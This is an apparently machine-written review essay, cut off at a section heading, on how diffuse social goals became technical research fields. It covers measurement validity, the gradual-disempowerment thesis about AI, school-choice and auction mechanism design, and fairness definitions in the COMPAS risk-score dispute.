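# Precedents for Turning Diffuse Societal Goals into Technical Research Fields

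## Diffuse social goals and society-level AI alignment

A diffuse societal goal is an aim that many people share but nobody has yet defined precisely enough to tell whether society is meeting it. Fair schools, a safe climate and less poverty all began this way. Researchers have since turned several such goals into technical fields with their own measures, models and tests. Economists design the rules that assign pupils to schools, atmospheric scientists measure changes in the ozone layer, and development economists test poverty programs much as doctors test drugs.

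Some AI researchers now want to turn a newer goal, society-level AI alignment, into a technical research field. The goal is to keep economies, states and cultures responsive to people as AI takes over more of the work and decisions. It is currently about as vague as "a safe climate" was before anyone proposed a limit in degrees. Earlier efforts to turn diffuse goals into research fields, including the ones that went badly, are the best available evidence on whether this one can be made more precise.

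### What a technical field needs

Measles vaccination shows the ingredients in their simplest form. People agree on the object, a disease that doctors can distinguish from others, and on a measure, the number of cases. They have a model that links an action to the measure, in which a vaccinated child becomes immune and outbreaks die out when enough children are immune. Researchers can test the intervention by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated children. Clinics, school districts and health ministries can act on the result.

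Teaching children to read matters to just as many people and has attracted plenty of research, but with very different results. *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011) contrasts the great advances against once-deadly diseases with the small progress in how societies educate children. Three years earlier, Nelson and the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz had offered an explanation in *Nature*, which ASU News summarized in *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes*. They gave three conditions under which research can be expected to solve a social problem fairly quickly. The technology must itself contain most of the cause and effect that connects the problem to its solution. People must be able to judge its success by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Research must improve a standard technical core that already works. Vaccines meet all three conditions, which is why they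 succeed even in a health system that Sarewitz and Nelson call "notoriously dysfunctional". No method of teaching reading has won lasting dominance, and Sarewitz and Nelson found no compelling evidence that results had improved, even over a century.

Most diffuse societal goals are more like teaching children to read than preventing measles with a vaccine. Knowledge about them has to work through training, incentives, organizations and public policy, and a good idea can fail at any of these points. Sarewitz and Nelson want sponsors of research on such goals to describe it honestly, as long-term exploration with a significant chance of failure.

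*Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) takes an older and harsher view. It argues that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity, so a social policy cannot be correct or false in the way an engineering answer can. It adds that talking about an optimal solution makes no sense "unless severe qualifications are imposed first". A technical field does roughly this when it replaces a broad aim with a narrower one on which people can make progress. Whether the narrower aim still deserves the broad aim's name remains an open question.

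### Turning an aim into a number

Social scientists have a vocabulary for replacing a concept with a measurement. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it to computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*, where they thought researchers too often confused a concept with the number used to measure it. They call the concept a construct, and operationalization is the step that replaces it with a procedure yielding a number or a yes-or-no verdict.

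Even height needs operationalizing. Somebody has to decide whether hair and shoes count, and for a person who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. Once those decisions are made, each reading $\hat{h}_n$ equals the true height $h$ plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Taking more readings brings the average closer to the truth only if the errors average out to zero. Otherwise, the estimate becomes more precise but stays wrong. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites where collecting more profiles would not remove the error, because both men and women overstated their height, and men did so more often and by more.

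A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about. Income often stands in for socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. It works tolerably for a chief executive or a barista, but badly for an artist with a fortune in the bank and hardly any earnings. A proxy can also be measured wrongly. Human Rights Watch found that the British benefits system Universal Credit added up wages over a rolling one-month window. A claimant paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result.

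Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Many American school districts have scored teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low score although her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents all thought her excellent. A measure's validity is in doubt when it conflicts this badly with other good evidence. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, which suggests a more basic problem, that the measure was unstable. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is "always a matter of degree", so no single test can certify a measure once and for all.

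Jacobs and Wallach also separate two kinds of disagreement that are easy to confuse. Two people may share an idea of a good teacher but disagree about how to measure it. Or they may want different things from teachers, and better statistics will not settle that dispute because it is about values. Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about values openly, since an argument conducted in equations excludes many of the people affected by the result.

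AI has made it much easier to generate candidate measures of concepts such as trust or institutional quality. A researcher can now ask a model for dozens of plausible scoring schemes, each defining the concept slightly differently. But *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), a paper on measurement in economics, argues that the model cannot determine which scheme fits the research question. Researchers have to use theory and knowledge of the setting to rule out schemes that behave in ways the concept should not. Economists are still far from agreement on trust and institutional quality.

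A measure that is valid when researchers first adopt it may not stay valid. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to track. In Texarkana, around 1970, private contractors taught struggling pupils for fees that depended on the pupils' gains in test scores, and the contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. They argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that test, and that they had delivered it. They were literally right, because when an operationalization replaces the aim, people can satisfy it without achieving the aim.

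The law describes a pressure, and the damage it does depends on the stakes and the safeguards. In Chicago in the same period, many people trusted the census more than the vote count, even though elections had far more elaborate protections against fraud. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while hardly anyone had yet used the census for much. In Texarkana, an outside evaluator caught the contractors.

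### Gradual disempowerment

Most technical work on AI alignment concerns intent alignment, which means getting an AI system to try to do what its operator or user wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if this work succeeded.

The paper starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, with many ugly exceptions, for two reasons. The explicit reason is that people vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. These systems have also depended on people to run, and the paper treats this implicit reason as possibly the more important one.

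A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she has the money because someone pays for her work. In the United States, pay for labor has stayed near 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. So people's wants and efforts drive most economic activity, without anyone having to plan it that way.

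States have depended on people too, for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that needed skilled workers and willing recruits had a reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with rentier states, which live largely off income such as oil revenue, so they need less from their citizens and can be less responsive to them. Culture has had a cruder safeguard, in that a destructive ideology needs living followers and so tends to die out if it ruins its own community.

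AI could remove the need for people in all three places. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to a competitor that hands decisions to faster systems, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. As wages shrink, a smaller share of spending reflects what ordinary people want. As tax revenue shifts from wages to the profits of AI, governments have less to lose by neglecting the public. The combined result can diverge from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asked.

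Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy part of society to correct an unhealthy one can shift the burden elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on their work or taxes. In the milder outcome they describe, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over society. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues believe the loss of influence could be permanent, and count that as an existential catastrophe.

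The figures on wages and spending show how much the economy depends on people now, but not what would happen if that dependence ended. For that, Kulveit and colleagues rely on the comparison with rentier states and on reasoning about incentives, and they concede that nobody has ever seen a society without the implicit mechanism. Gradual disempowerment is best read as a hypothesis with a clear causal story but, so far, no way to test it.

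### Competing ideas of what to work on

Kulveit and colleagues call for basic research into "ecosystem alignment", their term for keeping human values and agency intact within large systems of people and AI. They suggest borrowing from systems ecology, institutional economics and complex systems research. They also list possible indicators of human influence, but admit that for many of these systems they "lack external reference points" against which to measure alignment.

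That admission is serious because a measure needs an independent check. The natural check on whether an economy or a state serves people would be what people buy, how they vote and what they say they want, but by the paper's own argument AI may come to shape all of these. Other things a technical field needs are also scarce. Kulveit and colleagues say that researchers still have to work out what it would mean for a large, complex system to serve individuals, and they know of no concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. A country that limited AI on its own might also fall behind countries whose people had less influence.

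*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar worry and proposes a more definite target, which is to align AI systems and the institutions around them, at the same time, with what people value. Its main example is a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommendation algorithm tracks engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each level replaces the one below with a proxy, and by the top the user's original wish has almost disappeared. A related problem arises in schools, where once politics settles on test scores, parents and voters argue about how to raise them and stop discussing how to produce creative or well-rounded citizens. Edelman and colleagues think the remedy is to represent values more richly than preference rankings or loose text can. They also warn that without a clearer specification,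 "sociotechnical alignment", the broader label for such work, could become an umbrella term that gives developers and policymakers little guidance.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, treat alignment as one defense among several. They want to put resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover, at the center because they consider it the most neglected. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will be set by how fast people and organizations change. Two of them had made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which rejected the idea that technology alone determines its social effects. They also want to reform institutions, since leaving them as they are would waste much of what AI could offer. If AI speeds up drug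 discovery, for instance, clinical trials become the bottleneck, so the question becomes how to make drug testing faster and more efficient.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether institutions will keep needing people, and so remain worth relying on, while they adapt. They disagree less about speed, because the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues does not depend on a sudden leap in AI. Slow adoption would not refute it, though it would leave more time to respond. If institutions will keep needing people, the priority is to measure particular harms and bottlenecks and to repair institutions one at a time. If that need is fading, every such repair could succeed while people's overall influence still declined, so someone would have to measure that influence directly.

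### Eight conversions

Earlier fields faced their own versions of this problem and took quite different routes out of it. Eight of them make up the record to examine:

- Fair division became an allocation rule, a procedure that turns people's stated preferences into school places or kidney matches.
- For fair treatment by algorithms, computer scientists wrote a formal constraint, a mathematical condition that a decision system must satisfy.
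- Protection of the ozone layer came to rest on physical measurement of the atmosphere.
- A safe climate became a quantified target, a ceiling on warming in degrees.
- Epidemic control grew out of a reporting network, through which doctors and laboratories pass on cases to a body that can respond.
- Work on poverty adopted the controlled comparison between people who receive a program and similar people who do not.
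- Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, offered feedback steering: watch the indicators, compare them with the goal, and correct course.
- Respect for human values in technology became a design practice, in which designers consider the people a system will affect, and often work with them, before they build it.

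## Mechanism design and market design

The rules that now assign pupils to schools grew out of an argument about whether a government could run a whole economy. Between the world wars, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that socialist planners would fail because, without market prices for machines and raw materials, they could not tell a cheap method of production from a wasteful one. Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, replied that planners could find good prices by trial and error, raising the price of whatever ran short and lowering the price of whatever piled up. Friedrich Hayek thought planners could never know enough, because the knowledge they needed was scattered among millions of people and much of it, such as which machine was idle that week, would never reach a central office.

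Neither side won the debate between Lange and Hayek. In a lecture on the Nobel Prize website (2018), the economist Roger Myerson attributes this to the limits of price theory, which gave economists little help in judging institutions that did not rely on prices. A speaker at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings recalled that Leonid Hurwicz, an economist at the University of Minnesota, responded to Hayek's claim that markets process information wonderfully by asking, "what does that actually mean?" While others tried to plan whole economies by computer, Hurwicz looked for a way to compare institutions. According to the Nobel Prize's *Speed read* on his work, the discussions between Lange and Hayek had led economists to see institutions as ways of communicating, and in 1960 Hurwicz introduced a general mathematical framework for analyzing them.

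### Private information and incentives

Suppose a charity is selling a painting and wants it to go to whoever values it most. Each person $i$ knows how much the painting is worth to her, but the charity does not. This value is her private type, $\theta_i$. The charity's goal is a social choice function, $f$, which gives the desired outcome for every possible combination of types. A mechanism is a procedure for reaching that goal. It consists of a set of messages each person may send, such as bids, and an outcome rule that turns any combination of messages into a result, including who pays what.

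People choose their messages to suit themselves. If the charity gave the painting away to whoever reported the highest value, everyone would exaggerate. If the highest bidder had to pay her own bid, everyone would bid less than the painting was worth to them. Hurwicz called a mechanism incentive compatible when honesty is in each person's own interest. In the strongest version,

$$u_i\big(f(\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)\;\ge\;u_i\big(f(\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i\big)$$

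for every person $i$, every true type $\theta_i$, every false report $\theta_i'$ and every combination $\theta_{-i}$ of reports from the others. Here $u_i$ is how much person $i$ benefits from an outcome, so the inequality means that she never does better by lying, whatever anyone else does. A weaker version, Bayesian incentive compatibility, requires only that honesty pay on average, given her beliefs about the others and assuming that they are honest too.

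An auction that the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961 meets the stronger condition. Everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values a painting at $600 gains nothing by bidding $500, because her bid does not set the price she pays, and she would lose the painting to a rival who bid $550. Bidding $700 changes the outcome only if the highest rival bid is between $600 and $700, and then she pays more than the painting is worth to her.

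The revelation principle, which several economists worked out in the 1970s, makes it manageable to search through all possible mechanisms, even though their messages can be anything from a nod to a long contract. Suppose each person in a mechanism has a best strategy for each type she might have. She could instead report her type to an agent who plays that strategy for her. She has no reason to lie, because a lie would only make the agent play a strategy that she could have chosen herself and would have rejected. The agents and the original mechanism together form a new mechanism in which everyone reports honestly and the result is the same as before. So if no honest-reporting mechanism can reach a goal, no mechanism can. The principle does not rule out other, worse equilibria in the new mechanism, and Eric Maskin developed a separate theory to deal with them.

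In 1983 Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite used the principle to prove that even a sale between two people cannot always go through when it should. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) illustrates the result with Erika, who owns a piano, and Peter, who might buy it. They should trade whenever the piano is worth more to Peter than to Erika, but neither knows what it is worth to the other. Suppose each value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, both name a price at the same time, and they trade halfway between the two prices if Peter's is higher. Erika gains by asking for a bit more than her value, and Peter by offering a bit less than his. In the best equilibrium, if the piano is worth $500 to her and $700 to him, she asks for about $583 and he offers $550. They don't trade, although a sale would have made them $200 better off in total.

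They trade only when Peter's value exceeds Erika's by at least $250. They miss about 44 percent of the worthwhile trades but only about 16 percent of the possible gains, because the missed trades are the least valuable. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure does better on average unless someone forces the pair to take part or subsidizes them.

The theorem covers planners as well as markets, since Erika and Peter would exaggerate their values to a planner in the same way. Private information causes losses under any institution, and economists could now ask which institution keeps them smallest. The answer depends on the good. For ordinary private goods such as pianos, auctions in which both buyers and sellers bid are often as good as any other mechanism. Markets can do badly with public goods, which many people enjoy at once, and a government that taxes the users may do better.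 Hayek had been right that scattered knowledge is important, but the theory did not show that markets are always best.

### Deferred acceptance

Public school systems do not sell places to the highest bidder, so they need a mechanism without prices. The mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described one in 1962, called deferred acceptance. Take three pupils and three schools with one place each, all with the following rankings:

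| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | East | South |
| Ben | North | South | East |
| Cleo | East | North | South |
| North | Cleo | Ben | Ana |
| East | Ana | Cleo | Ben |
| South | Ana | Ben | Cleo |

1. Each pupil applies to her or his first choice. Ana and Ben apply to North, which holds on to Ben's application and rejects Ana. Cleo applies to East, which holds hers.
2. Ana applies to East, her second choice. East prefers her to Cleo, so it holds Ana and rejects Cleo.
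3. Cleo applies to North, which prefers her to Ben and rejects him.
4. Ben applies to South, which has a free place. Nobody is left without a school, so the procedure stops and the places become final.

Ana goes to East, Ben to South and Cleo to North. This matching is stable, which means no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Ben would rather be at North, for example, but North prefers Cleo. Gale and Shapley proved that the procedure always ends in a stable matching, and that each pupil gets the best school she could have in any stable matching.

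Stability can rule out swaps that both people want. Ana and Cleo would each get their first choice by swapping, but Ben also wants North, and North ranks him above Ana, so he could fairly object to her getting in ahead of him.

Honest ranking is safe for pupils because no acceptance is final until the end. Ana applied to East in the second round and still displaced Cleo, so she lost nothing by trying North first. Boston's old system made first-round acceptances final. Under that rule, Ben would have taken North and Cleo East, leaving Ana with South, her last choice. She could have avoided this by pretending East was her favorite, but only if she or her parents knew to do it.

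Under deferred acceptance, pupils cannot get a better place by submitting a false list, though doing so can change what other pupils get. If Ben put South first, Ana and Cleo would both get their first choices, and he would still be at South. Roth (2002), in *The Economist as Engineer*, states the general theorem that truthful ranking is always a best strategy for the side that applies. No procedure that always gives a stable matching can guarantee this for both sides, so schools may still gain from misreporting their preferences or their number of places.

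### The doctors' match

American medicine had arrived at much the same procedure a decade before Gale and Shapley. Hospitals began offering internships around 1900 and competed for good students by hiring them earlier and earlier. By the 1940s they were hiring two years before graduation, when they knew little about how a student would perform and students had seen little of the work they were choosing. Economists call this unraveling. Medical schools stopped it in 1945 by withholding transcripts and reference letters until an agreed date, but problems then arose in the days after offers went out. A student with one offer and a place on a better hospital's waiting list would stall until the deadline, and many people made hasty decisions that they regretted or broke.

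In the early 1950s the medical profession set up a national clearinghouse. Students and hospitals interviewed each other as before, then submitted rankings, and an algorithm proposed the matches. Alvin Roth, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize with Shapley, showed in 1984 that this algorithm was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers. The clearinghouse filled more than 95 percent of positions into the 1970s.

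Evidence on whether stability was the reason came from British regions, which had tried several algorithms for placing new doctors. The stable ones, in Edinburgh and Cardiff, lasted. The unstable ones all failed except those at Cambridge and the London Hospital, the two smallest markets. But Edinburgh differs in many ways from a city like Newcastle, where an unstable algorithm failed, so John Kagel and Roth compared the two cities' algorithms in a laboratory. Groups of 12 people played firms and workers, earned between $4 and $16 for a match, and lost $1 or $2 of that if they matched early. After ten rounds without a clearinghouse, some groups got Edinburgh's algorithm and others got Newcastle's. Early matching fell only in the groups that got Edinburgh's. The size of the effect means little because the setting was so artificial, but the experiment ruled out local differences between the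 cities as the explanation.

By the mid-1990s American medical students suspected that the match favored hospitals, and the match's board hired Roth to redesign it. He found that none of his theorems applied. About 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year were taking part as couples who wanted two jobs in the same city, and with couples in the market a stable matching may not exist. The theorems also showed only that things could go wrong, not how often or how badly.

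Roth and Elliott Peranson ran candidate algorithms on the rankings from earlier years and found a stable matching every time. Switching from offers by hospitals to applications by students changed the jobs of only about 20 applicants a year, roughly one in a thousand. The number might have been small only because people had learned to game the old system and submitted rankings that hid what they wanted. To check, Roth and Peranson simulated markets in which they knew everyone's true preferences. When each applicant ranked only a few hospitals, as real applicants do because they can attend only a limited number of interviews, the opportunities for gaming shrank as the market grew.

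Roth compares this work to building suspension bridges. A simple model with gravity and rigid beams explains why a bridge stands, but the engineer also has to deal with wind, water and soil, often by testing models because the equations are too hard to solve. In market design, experiments show how people behave under a rule, and computation shows how large the departures from theory are. The computations also showed that the new algorithm would affect few positions, so hospital directors had little reason to fight it. The board, which kept the final decision, voted for the algorithm in May 1997. The match first used it in 1998, and by 2002 it was placing over 20,000 doctors a year.

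### New York's high schools

New York had a similar problem assigning more than 90,000 pupils to over 500 high school programs. Until 2003, pupils applied to up to five programs, and each program could see where pupils had ranked it. In the last year of the old system, about 50,000 pupils received an offer in the first round, and some 17,000 of them received several. Three rounds of letters were too few to pass declined offers on to other pupils, and around 30,000 pupils ended up at schools they had not listed. Some schools also hid places from the central office to fill them later with pupils they preferred.

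In *The New York City High School Match*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth describe the replacement they helped design, a deferred acceptance system in which pupils apply to programs. In its first year, about 3,000 pupils went to schools they had not chosen, a tenth of the earlier number. They attribute much of the improvement to two simple changes, letting pupils list up to 12 programs and giving each pupil a single offer. The limit of 12 weakened the guarantee that pupils could safely list their true preferences, because a pupil who listed 12 very popular programs might get none of them. Over 22,000 pupils listed all 12. More than 5,100 pupils appealed their placements, including about 300 who had received their first choice.

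Abdulkadiroğlu, Agarwal and Pathak (2017), in *The Welfare Effects of Coordinated Assignment*, later tried to measure how much pupils had gained. They expressed satisfaction as a distance, using the rankings to estimate how much farther pupils would travel for a school they liked better. Their scale ran from sending every pupil to the nearest school with room to the highest average satisfaction that a planner who knew everyone's preferences could achieve. The new system achieved 80 percent of the possible gain. If families had made the best strategic choices they could under the old system, it would have fallen short of the new one by about 45 percent of the scale.

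Theorists had worked hard to refine the algorithm, but their best stable alternative would have added only 0.6 percent of the scale, and allowing trades like the one between Ana and Cleo would have added about 2.7 percent more. Most of the benefit came from coordinating offers at all, and it went mainly to pupils whom the old system would probably have left without a place. Their test scores and graduation rates also rose.

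Two of the three authors had helped with the original reform or its first evaluation, but the later results on scores and graduation do not depend on assuming that pupils' rankings reflect their true preferences. The 80 percent figure does depend on that assumption, and it takes the existing schools as given. A perfect score would mean that the city had distributed its good schools as well as possible, however few there were. Economists had therefore made real progress, but on a narrower aim than fair schooling. The designers acknowledged this limit in their first report, which concluded that New York "needs more good schools."

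### Spectrum and electricity

The US government used to give away licenses to broadcast on parts of the radio spectrum, first through hearings and from 1981 by lottery. In 1993 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to auction them, and the first sale took place in July 1994. The designers knew of an Australian auction in which a newcomer had won two television licenses with enormous bids. It had also placed a series of lower bids, and it withdrew the highest ones in turn until it got the licenses for far less. To prevent this, the FCC demanded deposits and made anyone who withdrew a winning bid pay the difference if the license then sold for less.

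Licenses are often worth more together than apart. Suppose two neighboring licenses are worth $100 million each to a company that gets both, but only $50 million each on their own. If it bids $80 million for each and wins only one, it loses $30 million. The economists Preston McAfee, Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, all working for telephone companies, proposed selling the licenses simultaneously in rounds and keeping every auction open until nobody wanted to raise any bid. Companies could then see when a package was becoming too expensive and change plans. Under an activity rule, a company that did not keep bidding lost the right to bid on as much later, which stopped companies from waiting until the end to bid.

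The FCC had run more than two dozen such auctions by 2002 and raised many billions of dollars, revising the rules when problems appeared. Some bidders had used the last three digits of their bids to signal to rivals which licenses they wanted, so the FCC restricted bids to preset amounts. In another sale it let winners pay in installments, and all the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy. Revenue and smooth operation don't fully measure the auctions' success, because Congress had asked for licenses to go to whoever would use them most efficiently, and nobody could directly observe how much each company valued them.

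California's electricity market failed because economists designed only some parts of it, while others remained under regulation. Utilities had to buy power at unregulated wholesale prices and sell it to households at regulated ones. When wholesale prices rose far above what they could charge, the utilities came close to bankruptcy. Even a sound auction could not have closed that gap, because the designers' rules did not cover retail prices. A school match, by contrast, controls nearly everything that affects its result, from the applications to the final offers.

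### The normative gap

A mechanism may work as intended and still serve the wrong goal. In *The normative gap*, Hitzig (2019) examines how economists redesigned school assignment in Boston, a city with a long history of conflict over racial segregation. She draws on the philosophical distinction between ideal theory, which describes a just society, and non-ideal theory, which asks what to do in an unjust one. She argues that mechanism design can put an elaborate ideal theory of justice into practice without anyone having chosen it. This creates a "normative gap" between what policymakers wanted and what the design achieves. Turning a contested question into a technical one also makes it harder for people to object on moral grounds.

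Companies can use the same mathematics for their own ends. *Design choices*, by Viljoen, Goldenfein and McGuigan, shows this in online advertising. Facebook sells advertising with an auction descended from Vickrey's. For search advertising, Google chose a simpler variant that doesn't guarantee that honest bidding is best. Google also runs these auctions continuously and can learn from past bids. If an advertiser bids $10 and the next-highest bid is $4, a second-price rule charges about $4, but a seller who has learned what the advertiser will pay can set a minimum price of $9. Viljoen and colleagues cite evidence that buyers in most Google auctions pay the minimum price. The classical theory assumed that a designer needed people's cooperation to get their private information, but a platform can collect much of it by observing their behavior.

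When companies use mechanism design for their own profit, they depart less from the theory than Viljoen and colleagues suggest. The theory can serve any goal, including a selfish one, and economists had long used it to find the auction that earns a seller the most. The criticism is strongest when applied to the field's reputation, which lets a company present a system built for its own profit as a neutral way of coordinating everyone's choices.

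In a reply to Hitzig, *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez 2023), by an economist who worked on the Boston reform, argues that designers go wrong when they choose an objective themselves and then optimize it. Sönmez says they should find out what the people responsible for an institution are trying to achieve, identify where it fails by that standard, and change only what causes the failure. If several designs would meet the stated aims, the economist should lay out the options and leave the moral choice to policymakers. In 2005, Boston's officials had to choose between an algorithm that would have allowed trades like Ana and Cleo's and deferred acceptance, which would not. They chose deferred acceptance because they cared more about respecting priorities and having a system parents could understand.

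Sönmez also points out that officials, and not just economists, can create a normative gap. From 1999 to 2013, Boston's official policy gave children priority for half the places at schools near their homes. But a decision about how to code the algorithm canceled nearly all of the effect, and neither parents nor officials noticed. After Sönmez and his colleagues exposed this, the superintendent told the school committee that the priority "does not in fact actually help students attend schools closer to home", and the city dropped it.

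The approach has a respectable record. In 2021 the US Army adopted a new system for assigning cadets to branches, and 15 states distributed Covid-19 vaccines using reserve systems, which set aside shares of a scarce supply for different groups. But Sönmez's method requires someone to decide whose aims count, and a school board's aims may differ from those of the families with the worst schools. Minimal change also tends to leave the surrounding injustice in place, and that injustice is a large part of what non-ideal theory is about. The method also does little to answer the criticism from Viljoen and colleagues, since a designer could follow it faithfully for a platform that wanted higher profits.

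Sönmez himself recommends the method only where the people in charge have clear and feasible goals. He saw no advantage in using it for the 2017 auction that moved spectrum from television to mobile broadband, because the auction was too complex. The economist Glen Weyl, a critic of the field, attacked that auction in *How Market Design Economists Helped Engineer a Mass Privatization of Public Resources*. He has also complained that leading designers would rather advise officials quietly than argue in public.

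Some designers have since accepted part of the criticism. In *Inequality and Market Design*, Dworczak argues that the field has not responded sufficiently to policymakers' concern about inequality, and he has begun to build a theory that takes it into account. An auction gives a good to the highest bidder, so a rich buyer may outbid a poor one who needs it more. To correct for this, a designer has to decide how much more a dollar should count when it goes to a poorer person, and that decision does not follow from any theorem.

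## Algorithmic fairness

American regulators had a numerical test for discrimination long before computer scientists took up the subject. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment. Courts came to apply it to practices that look neutral but exclude one group far more than another, which lawyers call disparate impact. In 1978 federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact. Psychologists had been arguing since the 1960s about what makes an admissions test fair to Black and white students.

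Machine learning reopened the question, because banks, employers and courts began to rely on predictions drawn from patterns in data rather than from written rules. Telling the software to ignore race does not help much. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) points out that other data can reveal it, as a home address often does. Around 2010 a few computer scientists started to write non-discrimination as a mathematical condition that a program must satisfy. Workshops on the subject began in 2014, a dispute over a criminal risk score made it famous in 2016, and by 2018 the researchers had their own annual conference.

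### Four definitions

Take a bank deciding who gets a loan. Let $A$ be the applicant's group, with $Y=1$ if she would repay and $\hat{Y}=1$ if the bank lends to her. Demographic parity requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1)$$

The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object that a bank could satisfy demographic parity by choosing good borrowers in one group and choosing almost at random in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. A bank with little data on the second group might do this without meaning any harm. When the groups repay at different rates, demographic parity would also forbid a bank from lending to exactly the people who will repay.

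Their alternative, equalized odds, compares like with like. The bank must approve the same share of good borrowers in each group, and also the same share of people who would default:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=0,Y=y)=\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid A=1,Y=y),\qquad y\in\{0,1\}$$

If 80% of the people who would repay in one group get loans, 80% of those in the other group must too, even if one group contains more of them. The approval rate must also match among people who would default, though a weaker version, equal opportunity, drops this requirement. A bank can meet either condition without rebuilding its software by setting a different cutoff for each group and sometimes deciding borderline cases by chance. Under these conditions, the bank bears more of the cost of predicting badly for one group, which gives it a reason to collect better data.

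Calibration requires scores to match outcomes within each group. If a bank gives a set of applicants an 80 percent chance of repaying, about 80 percent of those in each group should repay. Otherwise a loan officer would have a reason to read the same score differently for applicants from different groups.

All of these conditions compare groups, so each can hold while a particular person gets an absurd decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed individual fairness, under which similar people get similar treatment. Let $d(x,y)$ be a number from 0 to 1 for how much two applicants differ in ways that matter to the loan, and let $M(x)$ be the probabilities with which applicant $x$ is approved or refused. The condition is

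$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. If two applicants differ by 0.05, their chances of getting the loan can differ by at most five percentage points. Within that limit the bank may pursue whatever it likes, and a computer can find its best policy efficiently.

The similarity metric $d$ is hard to find. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and they wanted it to stay public and open to revision. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) required only a small random sample of comparisons, but it protected similar subgroups rather than every pair of people. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether a nurse with three years of steady pay is similar to a builder with six years of uneven pay.

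### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 reporters at ProPublica compared its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what those defendants did over the next two years. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives these figures from the same data:

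| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (labeled high-risk, among those who did not reoffend) | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (labeled low-risk, among those who did reoffend) | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica called the tool biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants had more often been labeled low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, and several academics replied that a given score meant the same thing for both races. The table also supports their reply, since it implies that about 62 percent of Black defendants and about 59 percent of white defendants labeled high-risk went on to reoffend.

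ProPublica and Northpointe were answering different questions. ProPublica looked at people who had not reoffended and asked how the tool had scored them. A judge at a bail hearing cannot start there, because she does not know who will reoffend. She sees only a score and needs to know how likely a defendant with that score is to reoffend, which is the question Northpointe answered. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care more about ProPublica's question.

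Both sides relied on records of later arrests and charges because they could not observe crime itself. If police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing, and a score can be well calibrated to those records even though they are a biased measure of crime.

The harm from an error also depends on what the court does with the label. Chouldechova considered a policy of giving high-risk defendants the harshest permitted penalty and low-risk defendants the mildest. Under this policy, the racial difference in average penalty among people who would not reoffend equals the difference between the two penalties multiplied by the racial difference in false positive rates. The PCRA, a tool used in the federal courts, is instead meant to guide efforts to reduce a person's risk. A high PCRA score may bring help, so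 a false positive could leave someone better off.

### Why the definitions conflict

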